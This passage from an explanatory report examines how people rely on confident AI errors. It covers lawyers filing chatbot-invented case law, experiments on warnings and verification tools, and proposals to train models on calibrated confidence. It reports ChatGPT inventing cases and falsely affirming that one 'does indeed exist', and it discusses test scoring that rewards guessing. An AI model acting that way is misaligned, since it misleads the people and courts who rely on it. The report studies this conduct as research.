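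A chatbot's inconsistency can also partly test its moral claims, even if we don't know which answer is right. Suppose it answers the same dilemma 100 times, with 60 "yes" and 40 "no", and exactly one of those answers is right. It can be right at most 60% of the time, so if it always sounds 90% sure, it is overconfident by at least 30 percentage points. The test misses a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. It also requires many copies of the same conversation, and a user sees only one.

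## Invented court cases in legal filings

Unlike personal advice, a court citation can be checked for accuracy, because the case it names either exists or doesn't. Lawyers can usually check this quickly, yet hundreds of them have filed documents citing cases or quotations that an AI invented. These filings show that confident AI errors do harm outside the laboratory, but it is harder to establish why the lawyers accepted the errors.

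### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late under the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that a bankruptcy had stopped the two-year time limit from running. He had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what happened next.

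Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from press reports and relatives, and he assumed it was "like a super search engine". He told it to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. In a declaration reproduced on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Schwartz said he had also asked for the cases themselves and received a "brief excerpt" each time. He thought the program was picking out the passages that matched his search.

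A search engine can return misleading documents, but it doesn't write them. By his own account, Schwartz thought ChatGPT was passing on the words of judges, so he gave its answers the authority of the courts without crediting ChatGPT itself with legal wisdom.

Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief on 1 March. LoDuca checked the style, read none of the cases, and trusted Schwartz because they had worked together for more than 25 years. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz testified that when he read this, he still thought ChatGPT must be finding them somewhere, and that they might be unpublished or hard to access. At some point he had searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without finding it.

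Castel could not find several of the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. *Varghese* starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a complaint by another man who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Another invented decision cites itself as precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish" and thought the opening passages were enough to reveal the problem.

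When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, one of the cases it had invented, was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. Schwartz's first affidavit suggested that this answer had misled him. Less than two weeks later, he declared that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. If the second account is true, the answer came too late to cause either filing. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

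The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He also wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the mistake soon after Avianca's reply. The penalty does not reflect all the harm, because Avianca's lawyers and the court also spent time looking for cases that did not exist. Even the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their brief, though they quickly corrected it.

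### How many cases have come to light

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Because it counts decisions rather than filings, it leaves out fake citations that no court discussed. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), Robert reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026.

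The quarterly figures for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The decline is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the fourth quarter still had more than five weeks to run and decisions take time to be added to the database. On 10 October the database listed only 2,184 decisions, but the November figures imply that about 2,217 date from before October.

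*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) argued in June that the number of filings citing invented cases was still growing steadily. However, its chart shows a running total, which cannot fall, and most of the decline in new filings came later.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in the database in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), a tracker kept by a barrister, includes both confirmed and suspected cases.

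Large, well-resourced firms have made the same mistake. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions false material in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware lawyer who led his firm's subcommittee on AI, and so almost certainly knew that AI tools make things up. The firm's rules called for an experienced lawyer to review anything an AI produced, and over 200 of its staff had taken a course on AI ethics. He used an AI search tool to help draft a brief, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed it without checking the cases himself. When his opponents pointed out invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

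Sanctions vary widely, and some courts only issue a warning. Among the payments by American lawyers that Vaquill found, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these figures include opponents' legal fees as well as penalties. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge had also imposed sanctions that ended the case. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

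These amounts are a poor measure of the harm the errors did. Several courts wrote that they would probably, or might, have been more lenient if the lawyers had been open about the mistake, so part of each penalty is for how the lawyers acted after somebody noticed it.

### Rulings that judges withdrew

In October 2025, two federal judges explained how AI errors got into their rulings. The rulings misquoted state law, named people not involved in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Julien Neals in New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Henry Wingate in Mississippi wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity "as a foundational drafting assistant". Both said the rulings had not gone through their usual review, according to The Star's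 *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

Both judges withdrew the rulings after litigants pointed out the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. A year later, an appeals court vacated Wingate's injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes and reassigned the case. His orders had cited invented parties, invented quotations and a nonexistent case, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*.

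The parties to a case must obey a court order while it is in force, even if they know it contains a mistake, whereas a user can ignore a chatbot. Senator Chuck Grassley argued in *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* that judges should meet a higher standard because of "the binding force of their rulings".

A ruling can also pass an error on to people who never used AI. A lawyer who looks up an invented case finds nothing, but one who looks up a real ruling that contains an invented quotation will find a document with a judge's name on it and may see no reason to check further. The people in these two cases were unusually well placed to notice the errors, since they knew who the parties were and what they had said. A lawyer who read the same ruling as a precedent for another dispute would not have known this.

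### What makes a legal tool look reliable

ChatGPT cited *Varghese* as "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", which specifies a volume, page, court and year. Such detail suggests that somebody has looked the case up, much as exact percentages made Claude's guesses about relationships look like measurements. It also makes the citation easy to check, so readers may assume that nobody would invent it. Schwartz said the cases had seemed authentic because they had captions, judges from the right places and detailed facts.

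Professional branding may have a similar effect. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer with a 40-year career was appealing a drug sentence for a client who could not afford a lawyer. A member of his staff used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to draft the brief from court documents, and he then worked on the draft for six hours. The brief cited real authorities but included three invented quotations and misrepresented two earlier rulings. It described one of those rulings as reversing a kind of sentence increase that the ruling had upheld.

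The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs, so the error also harmed someone who had not relied on the AI. The court warned that the risks remain even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor a tool. However, the lawyer said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and did not say that Westlaw's name had reassured him.

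Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments relevant to AI advisers that speak for an organisation, such as a company's customer service chatbot. Few studies test these advisers directly, and the effect of a branded interface is understudied, so they could not determine whether people check such advisers less than they check an ordinary search. They argue that marketing can suppress the doubts a disclaimer is meant to raise. One company they mention, DoNotPay, faced a $193,000 penalty for advertising, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

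Trusting an organisation's chatbot can be reasonable if the organisation is responsible for what the chatbot gets wrong. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Lawyers have less excuse for trusting a chatbot, because courts hold them responsible for checking their filings whichever tool they use.

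Specialised legal tools that search legal documents before answering still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites error rates for these tools from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites an earlier study of general-purpose models by Dahl and colleagues. Liu and colleagues had eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT respond to 92 requests for legal documents, then checked more than 8,000 citations.

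| Tools | What the rate covers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (published 2024) | Answers about federal court cases | 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) |
| Specialised legal research tools (published 2025) | Answers to legal research questions | 17% to 33% |
| ChatGPT models from late 2023 to late 2025 | Citations in drafted documents | About 25% (GPT-3.5), 1.23% (best GPT-4o), 6.57% (GPT-5.1) |

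The last row looks better than the second partly because it measures something narrower. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as wrong only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference, so they would not have counted the real but misrepresented rulings in *Farris*. A low error rate per citation can also mean a high rate per document. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at the GPT-4o rate and about a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate.

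All these tools are now old, and later improvements may explain the recent fall in court cases. The database cannot show whether specialised tools are safer in practice. Only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About half of those name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, but how often lawyers use each is unknown.

### Deference or neglect

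Lawyers may file the same brief whether they trust a chatbot completely or are too busy to check it. Liu and colleagues cite several lawyers who blamed a lack of time. LoDuca failed to read the cases because he was relying on a colleague, not because of his opinion of ChatGPT. Schwartz did rely on ChatGPT, but he also had a weak case and poor access to federal research, and he agreed that ChatGPT had become his "last resort".

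Lawyers' statements about their own beliefs are weak evidence, because they usually make them while trying to avoid punishment, and an honest belief that the cases were real helps to rebut a charge of bad faith. Castel rejected Schwartz's claim that until May he could not imagine ChatGPT inventing several cases. By then, Schwartz had read Avianca's reply, realised that the court could not find the cases and failed to find *Varghese* himself. Castel concluded that Schwartz was aware of a high probability that *Varghese* and another case did not exist, and had avoided confirming it.

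A person who no longer believes a source is not deferring to it. Schwartz's original mistake fits the claim about perceived authority fairly well, but much of the conduct that Castel punished came later. Correcting students after each answer had helped them resist a consistently wrong chatbot, but Schwartz had already submitted the cases under his colleague's name and would have had to admit the error to a judge.

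Neglect is a less convincing explanation for the errors of many people who represent themselves. Liu and colleagues note that these people often do not know that AI can invent cases, and that they lack access to commercial legal databases. They may be deferring to the chatbot, or they may have no better source of help. The database of filings does not record what they thought of the chatbot.

It also records only the errors that courts noticed, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate or went unchallenged. The count could therefore rise because detection improved, or fall because errors became harder to spot, such as false descriptions of real cases. Automatic checking does not yet fully solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal texts, a GPT-5 system with search tools caught 84% of them, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its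 warnings were false alarms.

Even a complete count would not show that perceived authority made the errors more harmful. That would require a comparison, for example between lawyers who got an invented case from a chatbot and lawyers who got the same case from a junior colleague. The court records contain no such comparison, so using them to support the claim means assuming that deference was the cause.

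Court filings are also unusual because opposing lawyers are paid to look for mistakes in them. Avianca's lawyers raised the problem within two weeks. This check can fail too. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports a dispute in which the lawyers on both sides had used AI. In *Farris*, the judges found the errors themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen with warfarin has no opposing lawyer or judge to check the answer.

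## Attempts to change how users rely on AI

When nobody else will check a chatbot's answer, the user has to notice any mistake. Several research teams have tried to help users do this without changing the model, by adding warnings, confidence signals or extra steps. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A measure that only makes people suspicious will also make them accept fewer right answers.

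### A traffic light beside each diagnosis

After their trial of planted errors, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases. For each case they could open a panel with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. For the control group, the panel showed only the recommendation. For the other group, it also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for that recommendation.

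The colour of the light depended on the average of three models' confidence ratings for the recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who had the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). Graders marked the same kinds of items as in the first trial, where flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. The gain is about half that drop, but the first trial used an older model and the comparison is loose.

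The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it combines the effects on cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice. If scores on the three cases with right advice stayed the same, scores on the three with wrong advice rose by about 15 points. If the nudge lowered scores by 5 points where the advice was right, it raised them by about 20 where the advice was wrong. Scores could also have risen on both, since an orange or green light might persuade a doubtful physician to take good advice.

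The physicians also got a second opinion from three models, not just a reminder to be careful. The control group had no second opinion, and this may explain most of the effect. A model that rates the finished text has a fair chance of spotting a mistake inserted by a researcher, but it might do worse with mistakes that a model made itself. GPT-5.1 wrote the original advice and was one of the three raters, so it could easily rate its own error highly, and the other two could share the error. Averaging the ratings of three models from different companies reduces this problem but does not remove it.

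A red light would also mean something different in a clinic. Half of the recommendations in the trial were badly wrong. If ChatGPT were right 85% of the time and the ratings were well calibrated, advice rated 80% would get a red light but still be right four times in five. A physician who took a red light to mean "wrong" would discard a lot of good advice.

### Warnings about how often the AI is wrong

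Qazi and colleagues combined a general accuracy figure with a signal for each case, so their trial cannot show whether the general figure had any effect. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested general information without such signals. Participants imagined they were clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue as positive or negative according to whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and was wrong on the ten with one particular 60:40 mixture of cells. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

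In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, some of the 198 people recruited online read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and the rest did not. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who had no AI. The right-hand column below covers samples with the opposite mixture, on which the AI was right.

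| Share of samples misclassified | AI's label wrong | AI's label right |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 5% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 6% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 6% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 3% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: same samples, no AI | 4% | 13% |

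Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group given no information, but only in the second half of the samples on which the AI erred. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who found that people accepted fewer recommendations when they saw either figure, and that which one they saw made no difference.

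The students' estimates of the AI's error rate cast doubt on the idea that better calibration will protect users. The true rate was about 17%. Students with no information guessed 22% on average, those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%. The students with no information, whose estimate was the most accurate, also accepted the most errors. Knowing how often a source is wrong doesn't tell a user which answers are wrong, and the other two groups' greater pessimism may have made them examine each sample more closely.

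The general warning had a large effect in the second experiment and almost none in the third, where the three-point difference was not significant. After the AI was turned off in the third experiment, people who had read the warning misclassified 15% of the samples that the AI used to get wrong. People who had not read it misclassified 24%, and people who had never had the AI misclassified 6%. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from adopting the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence is weak.

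None of the warnings noticeably reduced the benefit of correct advice. This is encouraging, but the task made it easy to overrule wrong labels and keep right ones, because anyone who doubted a label could check it by counting in the picture.

In all three experiments, participants who accepted more of the wrong labels reported more trust in medical AI, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.42. As in Shaw and Nave's study, they reported their trust after the task, so relying on the AI may have partly caused it. The warning hardly changed trust, which in the third experiment averaged 6.24 out of 9 with the warning and 6.31 without it. If warnings do help, they may do so by making people look again rather than by lowering their opinion of the AI.

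### Three measures on harder questions

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three measures on questions that are much harder to check. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

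The control group saw the advice alone. A second group saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw it with red and pink highlighting on the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw the model's reasoning without its answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice, because participants who already agreed with it had nothing to decide.

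| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| LSAT: followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Jars: moved towards good advice | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67% |
| Jars: moved towards bad advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |

All three measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice on the LSAT questions. Highlighting also seems to have lowered the rate at which they followed right advice by 14 points, and withholding the answer by 8, although neither drop was statistically significant. On the jars, withholding the answer lowered the rates of following wrong and right advice by more than 20 points each.

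To combine the two rates, Bo and colleagues divide the share of right advice that people follow by the share of wrong advice that they follow:

> appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice followed ÷ share of wrong advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. On the LSAT questions, the ratio was 1.17 with plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer. This was the only significant improvement on those questions, and no intervention significantly improved the ratio on the jars. The disclaimer result needs replication because it rests on two questions and a p-value of 0.04 among about three dozen comparisons with the control group.

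None of the measures significantly changed people's final accuracy. On the LSAT questions, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it, but it would have reached 62% if people had always known whether to trust the model or themselves.

Across the groups, people's confidence on the LSAT questions rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. Only the disclaimer group gained significantly less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice. Only highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate, but it did not make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad on either task, which suggests that lowering people's opinion of a model is not enough to improve how they judge its advice.

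### How a warning can leave users worse off

The deferential user from the earlier example accepts 90% of a model's 900 right answers and 60% of its 100 wrong ones. Suppose a warning lowers these rates to 75% and 30%.

| In 1,000 questions | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 90 | 225 |
| Final errors, user right 50% of the time alone | 125 | about 178 |
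| Final errors, user right 95% of the time alone | about 67 | about 45 |

The warning halves the number of accepted errors and raises the appropriate reliance ratio from 1.5 to 2.5, but the weaker user ends up with about 50 more mistakes. This is because the warning also leads them to reject 135 more right answers, and they get half of those questions wrong on their own. The stronger user makes fewer mistakes with the warning, since they can usually replace a rejected answer with a right one. With these acceptance rates, the warning reduces mistakes only for people who would be right more than about 82% of the time alone.

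The model's accuracy matters as much as the user's. For the weaker user in the example, the warning would do more good than harm if the model were wrong more than a third of the time. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of their recommendations, and Bo and colleagues gave LSAT advice that was wrong about half the time. Experimenters do this to observe enough mistakes, but the high error rate makes caution look more useful than it would be with an accurate model.

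A warning can still be worthwhile if users' own mistakes do less harm than the model's. Going without a painkiller needlessly is much less serious than bleeding caused by taking ibuprofen with warfarin. In the example, the warning would be worthwhile even for the weaker user if accepting a wrong answer did nearly three times as much harm as one of their own mistakes. This is a reason to judge warnings separately for each kind of question, and perhaps to use stronger warnings for drug interactions than for film trivia.

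### Verification buttons

In principle, checking avoids this trade-off, because a person who finds a good source can reject the wrong answers and keep the right ones. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a built-in check reduces belief in false health information. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared set and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

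Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer, and clicking it was either optional or required to continue. The rest had no means of checking. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the option to check did so.

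People who chose to click may have been more doubtful from the start, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button. The compulsory button is a better test because it does not depend on who chooses to check. Every answer was false, so the experiment could not show whether checking would restore people's belief in a right answer they doubted. Participants also rated credibility and did not have to act on the advice.

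Most users cannot expect to have a ready-made way to check a chatbot's answers. Kim and colleagues' participants seldom clicked even on links that were already on the screen. People who already think that the chatbot knows best are presumably the least likely to check, although Liao and Sundar's results do not settle this.

In their study, the more conversational version seemed more credible because it made people less inclined to see the assistant as a machine incapable of subjective judgment. Style alone therefore changed what people thought of the source, which is relevant to its perceived authority. If a designer adds a verification button to a very chatty assistant, the chatty style may work against it by making the answers seem more credible.

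### Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's

Designers can also change when people see the AI's advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports skin-diagnosis experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The physicians were generally not swayed when the AI was wrong. But according to Columbia DBMI, both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion, and among physicians the effect was particularly strong when the AI's written explanation came first.

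Xu's account of why physicians usually resist bad advice suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence. A physician who reads the AI's diagnosis before examining the picture may look mainly for features that fit it, and so lose some of the advantage of expertise. But people who defer more to the AI also take more of its good advice.

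Cognitive forcing means building a step into a task that makes people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their designs required people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, made them wait for it, or showed it only on request. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

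Later experiments suggest that committing to an answer before seeing AI advice protects people only modestly. All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered alone first, which the researchers consider a kind of cognitive forcing, yet those who saw plain advice still gave in to wrong LSAT advice more often than not. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, most students who had seen the model do well gave up a right answer they had already committed to. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so committing may still have helped somewhat.

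Withholding the model's final answer forces people to think harder. In Bo and colleagues' jar task, people in that group spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. But they ignored good advice more often as well as bad, so some of them seem to have decided that working out the answer was not worth the effort. The bonus for a right answer was small, and people with more at stake might persist.

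Cognitive forcing probably suits people who are good at a task but rely on the AI too much. Others already give their own opinion too much weight, like the radiologists who would have done better by copying the AI. Asking them to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's could make them even less willing to change their minds.

### Disclaimers and AI training

A disclaimer that appears under every answer cannot show which answers are wrong. It can make people trust all of them less or remind them to check. This may be why Bo and colleagues' disclaimer helped with logic questions, where a reader can go back over the argument, but not with estimating the beans in a jar, where there is little to check. The type of task does not explain why Vicente and Matute's warning worked in one experiment and failed in the next, since both used the same task. Vicente and Matute also cite work by Vered and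 colleagues in which participants followed the AI's wrong recommendations even though they knew its advice was not always correct.

These experiments lasted minutes, and people who see the same disclaimer every day may stop reading it. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely, or varying them within the conversation. The first suggestion would replace a general warning with a signal about particular answers, much like the traffic light. It would work only as well as the system could predict its own mistakes.

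The value of AI training is harder to judge because neither of the trials by Qazi and colleagues had an untrained group for comparison. The nudge trial required at least ten hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating a model's output. In the earlier trial, planted errors still misled trained physicians.

People can know that an AI makes mistakes and still fail to catch them. Vicente and Matute's participants had to pass a practice test first, and those who worked without AI misclassified only 4% of the samples on which the AI erred. In the third experiment, more than four in five participants with the AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors, and they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure. Yet participants with the AI followed about a third of its wrong labels overall. Even if those who noticed no errors had followed every wrong label, those who did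 notice must have followed about one in five.

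## Proposals to train and test models on what users come to believe

Warnings and extra steps leave users to make up for a model's overconfidence. Developers could change the model instead, but researchers disagree about the goal. Some want a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right, and would let readers draw their own conclusions. Others would train the model on the conclusions readers draw, or have developers routinely measure how many of its errors people accept. These aims differ because readers can be overconfident even when a model states its confidence accurately.

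### Why tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper, written mostly at OpenAI, traces such made-up answers to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Anyone could use a model that wrote only valid statements to sort valid statements from invalid ones, so writing valid statements is at least as hard as sorting them from invalid ones. Roughly, the model's error rate when writing statements is at least twice its error rate when sorting them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell true ones from false ones unless it has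 seen them often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but the tests that developers use in later training discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

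Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question and to penalise errors accordingly:

> right answer: 1 point; "I don't know": 0 points; wrong answer: −t / (1 − t) points

With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it should decline, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Because the threshold is in the instructions, developers don't have to agree on one. They can test the same model at several thresholds and see whether it declines more often as the penalty rises.

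The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from test scores. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to models. The second is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Their definition seems to count "I don't know" as a failure, though, whereas Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors.

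Kalai and colleagues concede that an ideal penalty would reflect an error's likely harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the application and the users. Their scoring therefore gives a false statement about warfarin the same penalty whether the reader checks it with a pharmacist or acts on it.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers can also build the penalty into training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and rewarded it with this rule:

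> reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, and stating 100% earns only 0.20. Giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence would avoid the squared penalty but earn nothing.

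Some scoring rules leave this loophole open. If the squared term is replaced with a logarithm, another standard way to score forecasts, an answer given with an accurate confidence of 60% earns about −0.07, while the absurd answer still earns 0. Training would then favour answers that are certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues prove that their version rewards both the most likely answer and accurate confidence in it.

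The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions: rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% |
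| Similar questions: rewarded for confidence too | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% |
| Unfamiliar questions: before either training | 53.3% | 40 points | 54% |
| Unfamiliar questions: rewarded for right answers only | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| Unfamiliar questions: rewarded for confidence too | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy, and on unfamiliar questions it more than halved the calibration error that ordinary training produced. But the error on those questions was still large, at 21 points, and users ask about things that developers did not train for. The model's discrimination was 68%, so it often gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one.

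Later work has refined the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses both the confidence a model expresses while reasoning and the figure it gives at the end. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast real events under five scoring rules. All five in theory reward truthful probabilities, but the resulting models differed. The one trained on the Brier score was best at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the lowest calibration error.

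None of these scores depends on a reader. Damani and colleagues' model writes its confidence as a number in a separate field, and a chatbot could leave that number out or bury it in a fluent paragraph. Even people who see a calibrated number may not act on it as intended, so Nizri and colleagues concluded that calibration alone is not enough.

### Scoring a text by its reader's forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score the confidence of a model's readers rather than that of the model. A paragraph may contain a dozen claims, so it has no single confidence level to check, but a reader can answer questions about its subject and say how sure they are. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated for a given reader if its texts lead that reader to make well-calibrated forecasts.

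To train for this, they start with a trivia question, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's apple barrel. They turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject, and the model writes one. A reader then sees the paragraph and the original question, and spreads 100% across the possible answers. The model's reward is the logarithm of the share that the reader gives to the true answer:

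> reward = log(probability the reader gives to the true answer)

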